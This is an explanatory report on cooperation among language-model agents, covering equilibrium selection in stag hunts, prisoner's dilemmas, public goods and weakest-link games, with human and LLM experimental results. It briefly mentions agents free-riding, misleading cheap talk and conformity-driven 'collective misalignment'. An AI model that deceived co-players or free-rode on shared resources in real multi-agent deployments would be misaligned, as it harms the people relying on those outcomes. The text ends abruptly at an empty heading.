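# Can Groups of AI Agents Escape Bad Equilibria? Cooperation and Collective Reasoning among Language-Model Agents

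## What is a bad equilibrium, and what counts as escaping it?

A bad equilibrium is a stable state of a group that is worse for its members than another state they could reach together. It lasts because no member gains by being the only one to change. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and scholars have used it to explain failures as different as overgrazed pastures and reforms that everyone wants but nobody starts. Companies now use AI agents to trade, negotiate and manage shared resources alongside other agents, and groups of these agents can also settle into a pattern that serves none of their members well.

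The agents in this report are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that receive a goal, see some history and repeatedly choose actions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they acknowledge that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. The agents in most game experiments are only modestly autonomous and goal-directed. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave each model a prompt containing the rules of the game, a record of the rounds so far, and a request to choose between options with neutral names such as J and F. After the model answers, a program calculates the points and the next prompt includes the new round, so the model receives the group's history as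 text.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In experiments, the payoffs are points or small sums of money. A player's best reply is the action that earns it the most, given what the others do. A combination of actions is a Nash equilibrium if every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only its own.

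The idea comes from Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). One combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is the best available answer to the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, as long as players may randomise. The paper ends with the observation that all equilibria are worth the same to each player in a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily in other games. A game can therefore have two equilibria, one of them better for everybody, and nothing in the definition picks out the better one.

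A group can get a poor result without being in an equilibrium. In a bad equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior. Hammond and colleagues ran simulations in which two fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. Either driver could have fixed the problem by moving to the other side, so the pair was not in an equilibrium.

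### A worse equilibrium beside a better one

The standard example is the stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (Skyrms, 2004) treats it as a model of the social contract, since reform requires people to give up a safe option for a better one that works only if others join in. In the version below, a hare hunter earns a little more when the other hunts the stag, because they aren't competing for hares. Each cell shows what the hunter on the left earns.

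| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunts hare** | 3 | 2 |

Each player's best reply is to hunt what the other hunts. Stag yields 4 rather than 3 if the other hunts stag, and hare yields 2 rather than 0 if the other hunts hare. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, which means it gives every player a higher payoff than the other equilibrium.

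If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and hunting hare has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must exceed 2/3. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare, and hunts hare. That makes hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a two-player, two-action game with equal roles, this is the equilibrium whose action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives a shortcut, which is to compare the sums of each action's two payoffs. Hare's sum, 3 + 2, is greater than stag's, 4 + 0.

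The 2/3 is also the dividing line in a large population whose members meet in random pairs and drift towards whichever action has been earning more. If more than two thirds of them hunt stag, stag earns more and spreads until everyone hunts it. Below two thirds, hare takes over. Each of these ranges is a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a group drifts to a given stable state. The hare basin is twice as wide as the stag basin. In Skyrms's own main example, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so the boundary lies at 75 per cent and the hare basin is three times as wide as the stag basin. In both cases, a population in which nearly everyone hunts hare returns to hare after any small disturbance.

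When success needs everybody, agents in larger groups must be much surer of each other for cooperation to be worthwhile. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten language-model agents choose between hunting a hare, which yields 12 for certain, and joining a stag hunt, which yields 20 per hunter if all ten join and 0 otherwise. If each of the other nine joins independently with probability *p*, an agent that joins has an expected payoff of 20*p*⁹. This beats 12 only if *p*⁹ > 0.6, which requires a *p* of about 0.945. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of each companion should still hunt the hare, because the chance that all nine join is only 39 per cent. With the same payoffs, the required probability would be 60 per cent for two hunters and about 99.95 per cent for a thousand. This supports Hume's remark, quoted by Skyrms,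 that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

That calculation holds only if the agents choose independently. Ilami and Heydari's ten agents were copies of one model with the same instructions. If copies tend to choose alike, the chance that all nine others join is far higher than *p*⁹, and if they always match, the requirement drops back to 0.6. How alike their choices are is an empirical question. However alike they are, agents already hunting hare gain only if all ten switch. If fewer switch, each one that does loses its 12.

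### Mutual defection

A hunter who trusts the other does best to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma trust gives no such reason. Affonso used the usual payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects** | 5 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is therefore the better choice whatever a player expects the other to do. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which earns each player 1, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual cooperation. Some theorists (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to Sugden and Binmore) object that a problem of cooperation with this structure would have no solution. That seems right if players care only about these payoffs, because they could reach a better equilibrium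 only in a different game.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can create a better equilibrium. Skyrms takes a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in which each round is followed by another with probability 0.6. Suppose players either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Over the whole match, two of these conditional cooperators earn 5 each and two defectors earn 2.5 each. When the types meet, the defector earns 4.5 and the cooperator 1.5. This is a stag hunt, and its threshold is again 2/3. However, the players must not know in advance which round will be the last. Affonso told the models that they would play exactly ten rounds. By the textbook argument, nobody then has a reason to cooperate in round ten, hence none in round nine, and so on back to the first round.

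An equilibrium calculation shows which choices earn points, but not whether a given model is trying to earn them, so actual models may not play as the theory predicts. In Affonso's experiments, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models did not face the same set of opponents, but the gap was also large after an opponent had cooperated, when GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 92.8 per cent of the time.

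An old objection to the case for defection is stronger for copies of a model than for people. Suppose a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *q*. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3*q*, and defecting has one of 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. The usual reply is that a player's choice does not cause its replica's choice, and that defecting earns more whatever the replica does. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the equilibrium is the same on either view because its definition holds the other player's choice fixed.

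The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. In a common laboratory version, which both *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* and *Conducting interactive experiments online* use, four players start with 20 units each and decide how many to contribute to a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. A player who contributes *c* units earns 20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributed). A player's earnings when the other three all contribute everything, or all contribute nothing, are as follows.

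| Others who pay in all 20 | Earnings from paying in 20 | Earnings from paying in 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

In every row, a player earns 12 more by keeping the money than by paying it in. Each unit paid in costs the player 1 and returns 0.4, although it is worth 1.6 to the group. So nobody pays, and all four end with 20 when they could have had 32. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models in such games, notes that the same holds whenever the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players.

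A game's label is a poor guide to whether a better equilibrium exists. For example, some shared benefits arrive only once enough people contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an election in which 25 supporters of one side make up the whole electorate and 13 votes win. Nobody voting is an equilibrium, since a single vote would change nothing. Exactly 13 people voting is another, because each of their votes is decisive. The supporters can reach this better equilibrium and stay there without any change in the rules, even though people describe the problem as free-riding, which it partly is.

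Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction between agents that share a goal but fail to coordinate and agents whose incentives conflict with the common good. They expect the first problem to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are more pessimistic about the second, where more capable agents may produce worse outcomes. The stag hunt falls somewhere between the two, since both hunters prefer the same outcome but a hunter who goes after the stag alone bears the whole loss.

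### A majority that persists through conformity

Some bad states involve no payoffs. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 copies of a model in a group. They repeatedly picked one copy at random, showed it the opinions of all the others and asked which of two positions it supported. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing. On one pair of positions, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split drifted to the same side in every run. When 45 of the 50 started on the opposite side, virtually every run ended with the whole group on that side.

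This resembles a Nash equilibrium in that each agent's answer helps to keep the others from changing theirs, but it is not one, because without payoffs there are no best replies. "Bad" also has a narrower meaning here: the group holds the position opposite to the one its members favour when no majority influences them, whether or not that position is correct. On another pair, renewable energy against fossil fuels, the same model returned to its favoured side from every starting point, so conformity does not always keep a group in a bad equilibrium.

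### Avoidance and escape

A group has escaped a bad state if it was in one and got out, and has avoided it if it never entered. The two are easy to confuse because both end in the same place and most experiments start with no history of play. Ilami and Heydari report that their agents, copies of the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, came near the best possible result in the ten-agent hunt even when no agent could observe the others' moves. The average score, with later rounds counting for less, was 2,082 points, which is only about halfway between the roughly 1,540 points for twenty rounds of hare and the 2,566 for twenty successful hunts. The instructions also told the agents that everyone earns far more by coordinating on stag. The result is evidence about avoidance, because the agents had not been hunting hare beforehand. Some runs may have begun with failed hunts and recovered, but an average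 over whole runs does not separate these from runs that went well throughout.

Escaping a bad equilibrium should be harder than avoiding one. In the first round, an agent has no record of its companions' choices, so it can believe anything about them. After twenty rounds of hare, that record makes a probability of 0.945 seem absurd. A fair test of escape therefore starts the group inside the bad state, as De Marzo and colleagues did by assigning the opening opinions. Experimenters can easily do the same in a game with language-model agents by writing twenty rounds of hare into the prompt.

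For any result, then, we need to know whether the group was already in the bad state and, if it left, whether it did so by its own actions, with outside help, or because the rules changed. In the ten-agent hunt, agents leave by their own actions if some keep hunting stag at a loss until the rest join, or if they use a message channel they have had all along to agree on a date to switch. They leave with outside help if an operator tells all ten to switch, or opens a channel for them once they are stuck. The rules change if the operator alters how many points a choice earns, for instance by giving 12 points to anyone whose stag hunt fails. Trust would then hardly matter, because hunting stag could never earn less than hunting hare.

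For mutual defection, we also need to check how long an escape lasts. Players in a one-shot dilemma who meet new partners each time might all switch to cooperation even though the payoffs haven't changed. They would have left the bad state, but each could still gain by defecting, so their cooperation might not last.

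## How can a group leave a bad equilibrium, according to theory and human experiments?

Nobody in a bad equilibrium gains by switching strategies alone, so a group can leave only if several members switch at about the same time or if something changes what a person earns by switching alone. Economists have studied both possibilities since the early 1990s, mostly with games like the stag hunt, and have tested several methods on students who played for money.

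### Waiting for mistakes

A group can leave a bad equilibrium without a plan, through chance mistakes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, described a population in which successful actions spread, but in any period some players may choose another action by mistake. Most of the time the group stays in one equilibrium. Very occasionally, enough players err at once to push it into the other equilibrium's basin of attraction, and the spread of successful actions then carries it to that equilibrium. As the error rate falls towards zero, the group typically spends almost all its time in just one equilibrium, which theorists call stochastically stable. If all players err independently and at the same rate, this is the equilibrium that takes the most mistakes to leave.

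In one example, ten players repeatedly play the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Each round, every player picks the better reply to what the whole group did in the last round, which is stag only if more than two thirds hunted stag. Each player independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing the opposite.

The group leaves all-hare only if at least seven of the ten players err in the same round, because six stag hunters fall short of two thirds. Seven players can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, so the chance of exactly seven mistakes is 120 × 0.05⁷ × 0.95³. Including the cases of eight, nine and ten mistakes, this happens in about one round in twelve million. Leaving all-stag takes only four mistakes, which happens in about one round in a thousand. In the long run, the group hunts stag in roughly one round in 12,500. If the error rate is 1 per cent instead of 5, it does so in one round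 in 1.7 million. All-hare is therefore the stochastically stable state, although every player would prefer all-stag.

The wait grows very quickly with the size of the group:

| Players | Mistakes to leave all-hare | Average wait | Mistakes to leave all-stag | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 33,000 rounds | 2 | 44 rounds |
| 10 | 7 | 12 million rounds | 4 | 970 rounds |
| 20 | 14 | 56 trillion rounds | 7 | 29,000 rounds |

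At one round per second, ten players would take about 140 days to leave the all-hare equilibrium, and twenty players would take nearly two million years. So for a large group, the starting point matters far more than the long-run prediction.

In a related model that Peyton Young published in 1993, players see only a sample of recent rounds. According to a survey by Weidenholzer (2010), *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, this model also ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. In a stag hunt where hare is the safer bet, random mistakes are therefore much more likely to move a group into the bad equilibrium than out of it.

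### Meeting only one's neighbours

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) showed that the wait also depends on who meets whom. Suppose the players form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbors. A player with a stag hunter on one side and a hare hunter on the other hunts hare, the safer bet at even odds. If two adjacent players in an all-stag ring hunt hare by mistake in the same round, each gives the other a reason to keep hunting hare, and the players on either side of them switch to hare too. Hare then spreads around the ring. Some adjacent pair makes this mistake in about one round in 42 in a ring of ten, and in about one round in five in a ring of a hundred, so the wait no longer grows with the size of the group.

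This shortcut leads only to the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in this game is the bad one. A patch of stag hunters shrinks because each player at its edges has a hare hunter as a neighbour. Neighbourhoods help only if the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant. If a shared stag were worth 6 instead of 4, stag would be the better reply whenever more than 40 per cent of the others hunted it. Ten players who reply to the whole group would then need five mistakes to leave all-hare, which would take about 16,000 rounds. In a ring, two adjacent mistakes would be enough, and the wait would be about 42 rounds.

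Experiments with people gave similar results. In *Coordination and local interaction* (Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus, 1998), people repeatedly played a three-player game with one payoff-dominant and one risk-dominant equilibrium. Fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, whereas people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, a later set of experiments, also found less payoff-dominant play around a circle than in closed groups. The size of the neighbourhood made no difference in the long run.

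### If the players are copies of one model

The difference between seven mistakes and four matters so much only because the players err independently. Copies of one language model may not err independently, because they read nearly the same prompt. Even if the software samples each copy's answer separately, a phrase or an odd event in that prompt can make all of them more likely to switch.

Suppose something in the shared history raises every player's error rate from 5 to 50 per cent in one round out of a hundred. The average error rate rises only to about 5.5 per cent. But in such a round the chance of seven or more mistakes is 17 per cent, so the group of ten now leaves all-hare after about 580 rounds instead of twelve million. It also leaves all-stag sooner, after about 107 rounds, and hunts stag about 16 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes thus make both equilibria easier to leave,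 and counting mistakes becomes a poor way to predict where the group will be. Copies that hardly ever deviate, by contrast, could stay in all-hare practically forever.

The theory also assumes that players err equally often whether they are doing well or badly. Weidenholzer reviews the objection that dissatisfied players might experiment more. In the ten-player example, suppose the error rate is 5 per cent in all-hare but only 0.25 per cent, which is 5 per cent squared, in all-stag. Leaving all-stag still takes four simultaneous mistakes, but these now occur only about once in 120 million rounds. All-stag is then the stochastically stable state. The prediction for language models therefore depends on whether they explore more when their scores are poor, which experimenters can measure.

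Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) replaces the expected payoff with (1/β) log E[exp(β*R*)], where *R* is the uncertain payoff. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, and a negative β to bad ones. If β is 0.5 in the 4/3/2/0 stag hunt, a player hunts stag once 37 per cent of the others do, instead of 67 per cent. Ten players then need four mistakes to leave all-hare and seven to leave all-stag, the reverse of before. The paper assumes that all members of a population share one β, which is a strong assumption for people but a natural one for copies of the same language model. The choice of language model, or a line in the prompt about caution, could therefore decide which equilibrium a group ends up in.

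Weidenholzer describes models in which players copy whoever did best instead of working out a best reply, and these models often favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Suppose the ten hunters meet in five random pairs, and everyone copies the action that earned the highest score in the last round. If everyone is hunting hare and both members of a pair choose stag by mistake, they earn 4 each, more than anyone else, and the whole group hunts stag in the next round. This happens about one round in 80. The group returns to hare only if at least one player in every pair makes a mistake, which happens about one round in 110,000. Players also do better when they can choose whom they play with, because they can leave a place where everyone hunts hare, though anyone who cannot move may stay stuck there.

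It is not yet clear which of these rules describes language models. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) ran stag hunts among two to five copies of the same model while a program reversed some agents' visible moves. In one setting, success required three of five agents to hunt stag. When the program reversed four agents' moves, the visible moves succeeded in only 12 per cent of cases, but the agents' original choices would have succeeded in 78 per cent. The agents evidently did not give up on stag just because the record looked bad. But the games lasted at most four rounds, so there was little bad history to overcome. Simple rules for replying to the visible moves fitted many of the choices, though Liu and colleagues caution that a good fit does not show that the agents form beliefs in this way.

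### Higher rewards

A more direct approach is to make the good outcome worth more. In the stag hunt, raising the value of a shared stag from 4 to 6 lowers the confidence a hunter needs from 67 to 40 per cent. But everyone hunting hare remains an equilibrium, because a lone stag hunter still earns nothing. The reward works only if it changes what players expect of each other, or if it is large enough and certain enough to make the good action safe.

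The best-known evidence on how groups fall into bad equilibria comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. They used a weakest-link game, in which each person's payoff depends on their own effort and the lowest effort in the group. As Crawford (1991) describes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, groups of 14 to 16 students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking, then learned the group's minimum. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the minimum, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only $0.10.

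Any level of effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and 7 is best for everyone. But efforts started out widely spread and then collapsed, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students had reached the lowest level. The payoffs help explain why. Compared with an effort of 1, an effort of 7 earns 60 cents more if everyone else chooses 7 and 60 cents less if anyone chooses 1. A student deciding between the two therefore needs a better than even chance that all the others choose 7. With fourteen others who choose independently, that means being 95 per cent sure of each. With one partner, 50 per cent is enough, and in fixed pairs 90 per cent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the pairs changed every round, effort showed no clear trend, so keeping the same partner mattered as well as having only one.

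The experimenters then made effort free for some of the large groups that had just collapsed. In the first round 84 per cent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. But the improvement didn't last. Within five rounds of the cost returning, 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. One likely reason is that choosing 7 had been safe while effort was free, so the students learned nothing about who would take a risk for the group.

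In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper got more durable results with smaller groups and a reward that left some risk. *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations* (Brandts, 2009) describes the game. Four "employees" each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each earned 200 units, minus 5 for each hour of their own effort, plus a bonus rate times the lowest effort in the firm. The bonus rate was 6 for the first ten rounds, and most firms ended up at zero. The experimenters then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 for ten rounds.

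At a bonus rate of 6, an employee who moves from 0 to 10 hours loses 50 if anyone else stays at 0 and gains 10 if nobody does. The move is worthwhile only if the employee is about 94 per cent sure that each colleague will also move. At a rate of 14 the possible gain is 90, and the payoffs imply that about 71 per cent is enough (Brandts gives 76). All three bonus increases raised effort, but in the later rounds firms with the largest bonus, a rate of 14, had the lowest minimum effort. Brandts concludes that the increase worked mainly as a signal that it was time to change.

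Of the firms that faced a higher bonus, 38 had been at zero just before. Their fate depended on how many employees immediately raised their effort by 20 hours or more:

| Employees who responded strongly | Firms | Average minimum effort ten rounds after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15.6 |
| 2 | 15 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 9 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 30.0 |

Across the 38 firms, the minimum averaged about 23 hours ten rounds after the increase. These firms were already in the bad equilibrium, so the result is evidence that groups can escape one with outside help. It is also evidence that leaders matter, although nobody assigned employees to be leaders, so firms with several strong responders may have differed in other ways.

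Many of these escapes lasted after the bonus was cut. In one treatment the bonus rate went from 6 to 14 and back to 6. Eight of the ten firms had a minimum effort above zero when the rate was cut, and four of those eight either stayed at the level they had reached under the high bonus or eventually returned to it. In firms where effort fell, one employee cut back and others followed, but if the others held steady, that employee raised their effort again. Employees in this experiment could see everyone's effort. Brandts reports that turnarounds were much less likely when employees saw only the minimum, because nobody could notice a colleague trying to lead.

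The human firms had both bold and cautious people, and some of the cautious people followed the bold ones. Four copies of a model with the same instructions may not have this mix. They could all respond strongly to a higher bonus, which would be ideal, or all stay where they are. Giving the agents different instructions would restore the mix, but it would also make them less likely to all jump at once.

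### Talk

Talk can get everyone to move at once, provided the listeners believe it. A believable promise to cooperate is enough in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it gives a self-interested listener no reason to do the same. With the stag hunt payoffs used here, though, a hare hunter earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and only 2 otherwise, so even a player who plans to hunt hare wants the other to hunt stag. Either kind of player would therefore want to say "I will hunt stag." If a hare were worth the same whatever the other player did, a hare hunter would not have this reason to mislead.

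In their next study, Brandts and Cooper put a person in charge of each firm. After ten rounds at a bonus rate of 6, 77 of 86 firms had a minimum effort of zero. The managers then chose the bonus every round. Some could only set the bonus, some could also write to their employees, and some could both write and receive replies. Employees could not write to one another or see one another's efforts. Among the firms stuck at zero, average effort was highest with two-way messages, lower with one-way messages, and lowest with none.

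Brandts also analysed the managers' messages. Among the 39 firms that started from zero and had a message channel, managers with above-median earnings sent about twice as many substantive messages as the rest in the first five rounds, while paying almost the same bonus (8.9 against 8.7). After a round with zero effort, asking for more effort was associated with 28 per cent higher profits, laying out a plan with 36 per cent, stressing how good the bonus was with 25 per cent, and raising the bonus by one unit with about 6 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of messages, because one unit is a small increase and messages are free. Managers also chose their own words, so those who asked for effort may have been better managers in other respects. The effect of having a message channel doesn't have this problem, because the experiment's design determined which firms had one.

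A manager's message works because each employee thinks the others will act on it too. Copies of one model could have an advantage here because they are likely to read a message the same way. For the same reason, if one copy distrusts the message, the rest probably will too.

### A committed minority

Some members can also switch first and accept lower payoffs until the others join them. If three of the ten hunters always hunt stag, the group needs only four of the other seven to err together to leave all-hare. This takes about 5,200 rounds on average instead of twelve million. With four committed hunters, it takes about 450. Each committed hunter gives up 2 points a round in the meantime, so a self-interested player would not volunteer. An operator can instruct an agent to commit in this way, which is easier than finding people willing to accept the loss.

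In a naming game, random pairs of players earn a reward for choosing the same name, and the reward is the same for the old name and the new one. A player who knew everyone's choices would switch only when more than half of the others used the new name. Human groups seem to switch with a smaller share. In the best-known experiment, from 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had a committed minority push an alternative to a group's established convention, and found a critical mass of about 25 per cent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports that estimates of it from theory and experiments typically lie between 20 and 30 per cent.

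Limited memory may explain why the critical mass is below half. In a simple model of a large population, each ordinary member remembers its last three partners and uses the name most of them used. If a quarter of the population is committed to the new name, about 16 per cent of the ordinary members will have met at least two committed partners. Once they switch, 37 per cent of the population uses the new name, so more members meet two people who use it, and this continues until everyone has switched. In this model, any committed minority above 11 per cent is enough. If members remember five partners, the critical mass is about 17 per cent, and it approaches half as memory gets longer. By this reasoning, changing the convention among agents whose prompts contain a long history should take a larger committed minority than it does among people.

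A critical mass can also depend on how long the experiment runs. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, simple agents on a network adopt whatever most of their neighbours have been doing, while committed agents move around among them. In many set-ups the committed minority always prevailed eventually, and its size mainly affected how long this took. Committed agents overturned the convention faster when they moved more. A minority that fails to overturn a convention within fifty rounds might therefore succeed with more time.

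### Repetition

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can sustain cooperation between players who cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good, provided another round is likely enough. The probability required depends on the payoffs. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a probability δ of another round after each one, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

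But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. If the players are patient enough, cooperating only every tenth round and defecting in between is an equilibrium too, and it averages 1.2 points per round. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Repeated play can therefore have both good and bad equilibria. A player whose partner always defects earns 0 instead of 1 in any round in which it cooperates, and repetition alone gives it no reason to expect the partner to start cooperating.

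Crawford likewise argues that a repeated coordination game normally inherits the many equilibria of the single game, and that assuming players will settle on a good one takes as given what needs to be explained. The theorem also assumes that players value future points. Language models value them only as far as their training or instructions lead them to. An agent that treats each prompt as a separate problem will find mutual defection as hard to leave in a long game as in a short one.

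## Do AI agents pick the better equilibrium when they start afresh?

Groups of language-model agents often do well at the start of a game, when no player has let another down. Many models immediately choose high effort or contribute an equal share in games where human groups tend to be divided. But several experiments suggest that the agents do this more out of habit than from judgement about the other players, and the same habits can fail when the game changes slightly.

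### Two hunters with no record

Affonso's tests of 25 models include two stag hunts. One has the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. In the riskier one, two stag hunters earn 5 each, a hare hunter earns 4 if the other hunts stag and 3 if not, and a lone stag hunter earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag earns more on average only when 5*p* > 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*). This means *p* must be above 75 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the usual game. The models could not send each other messages. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) studied the effect of communication in games that include a four-player stag hunt.

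Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other and copies of themselves. The other nine, all stronger, played only against simple programs, such as one that always picks the same option. Affonso measured how often the two players' choices matched, and all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, with no consistent difference between developers. Cooperation in the social dilemmas varied far more. It fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

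A matching rate does not show which equilibrium the players reached. Two agents that hunt hare in all ten rounds match perfectly but earn half of what they could. Against a program that always hunts hare, hunting hare is the only way to match. The score also averages over six games, including matching pennies, where one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. Good players match only half the time in that game, so a model that matched every time in the other five would score about 0.92. The models therefore seem good at matching, but these scores don't show whether they favour stag, whether the extra risk puts them off, or whether newer models differ from older ones.

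*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more informative measure, which compares the players' earnings with the highest and lowest possible. Applied to joint earnings in the usual stag hunt, it gives two stag hunters a score of 1, two hare hunters 0.2 and a mismatched pair 0. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models cooperate more than people do and behave more alike, but they base this on several games combined and on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2. Starting afresh also doesn't guarantee that agents will reach the better equilibrium, as the middling score of Ilami and Heydari's ten hunters showed.

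### High effort in larger groups

Human groups fail most clearly in the weakest-link game, in which van Huyck's students fell to the lowest effort level within ten rounds. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on a version of this game. In each round, ten copies of a model each chose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earned twice the group's lowest effort minus its own. Each model played 50 games of five rounds.

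If all ten agents choose 10, each earns 10, and if all choose 0, each earns nothing. An agent that chooses 10 while another chooses 0 loses 10. Each unit of effort costs an agent half of what it earns from each unit of the group's minimum, as it did for the students, so high effort is worthwhile only if the odds are better than even that nobody else falls short. With nine others, an agent must be about 93 per cent sure that each one will choose high effort.

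The models did much better than the students. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, 64 per cent of weakest-link results came within 20 per cent of the best outcome. They cite an average effort of about 3 to 4 among human players after five to ten rounds. The same models did badly in social dilemmas. In one, ten agents could each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the experimenters tripled whatever remained and shared it equally. Each token left in the pool was worth 3 tokens to the group but only 0.3 to the agent that left it. In this game, 0.5 per cent of results came near the best outcome, compared with 2.4 per cent in a public goods game.

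These figures probably overstate how well the models coordinated. Kumar and colleagues measured average effort, but earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, which counts as close to the best outcome, yet nine agents have lost 10 each. The main prompt also included the statement that "the best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10". An alternative wording without that statement made no clear difference to results over all six games, but the statement could have affected results in this one.

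The smallest models, Gemma 3 1B and two small Qwen3 models, made some of the highest efforts in the weakest-link game, averaging between 9.9 and 10. They also took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the shared pool, and they contributed about 9 tokens per round in a game where 1 from each agent was enough to avert a disaster. A model that picks a large number in every game will look cooperative in the weakest-link game but greedy in the commons. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 distinguished better between the games. They took only about half of their allowance from the pool, but their weakest-link efforts were also lower, between 6.1 and 9.5.

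Kumar and colleagues varied the size of the group from 6 to 20 agents, and this made no clear difference either. Size should have mattered if the agents were weighing the risk that one of the others would fail them. By the same calculation as before, an agent would need to be 87 per cent sure of each of the others in a group of 6, but 96 per cent sure of each in a group of 20. Among people, pairs do far better than large groups. The estimate for the models is an average over all six games, so it could hide an effect in the weakest-link game. Still, the result fits the idea that the copies choose 10 because 10 is their usual answer.

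Prompting agents to reason about what the others were thinking moved play slightly closer to the best outcome, by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Prompting them only to think step by step had no effect. Models trained to reason at length did no worse on average than the rest, unlike the free-riding reasoning models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*.

Keeping effort steadily high is also easier when the right choice is the same for everyone and never changes. In a coordination task where group members had imperfect information about what the others were doing, *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found that the models were less steady than people. They overreacted, kept switching, and adapted little from one game to the next.

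### Options that stand out

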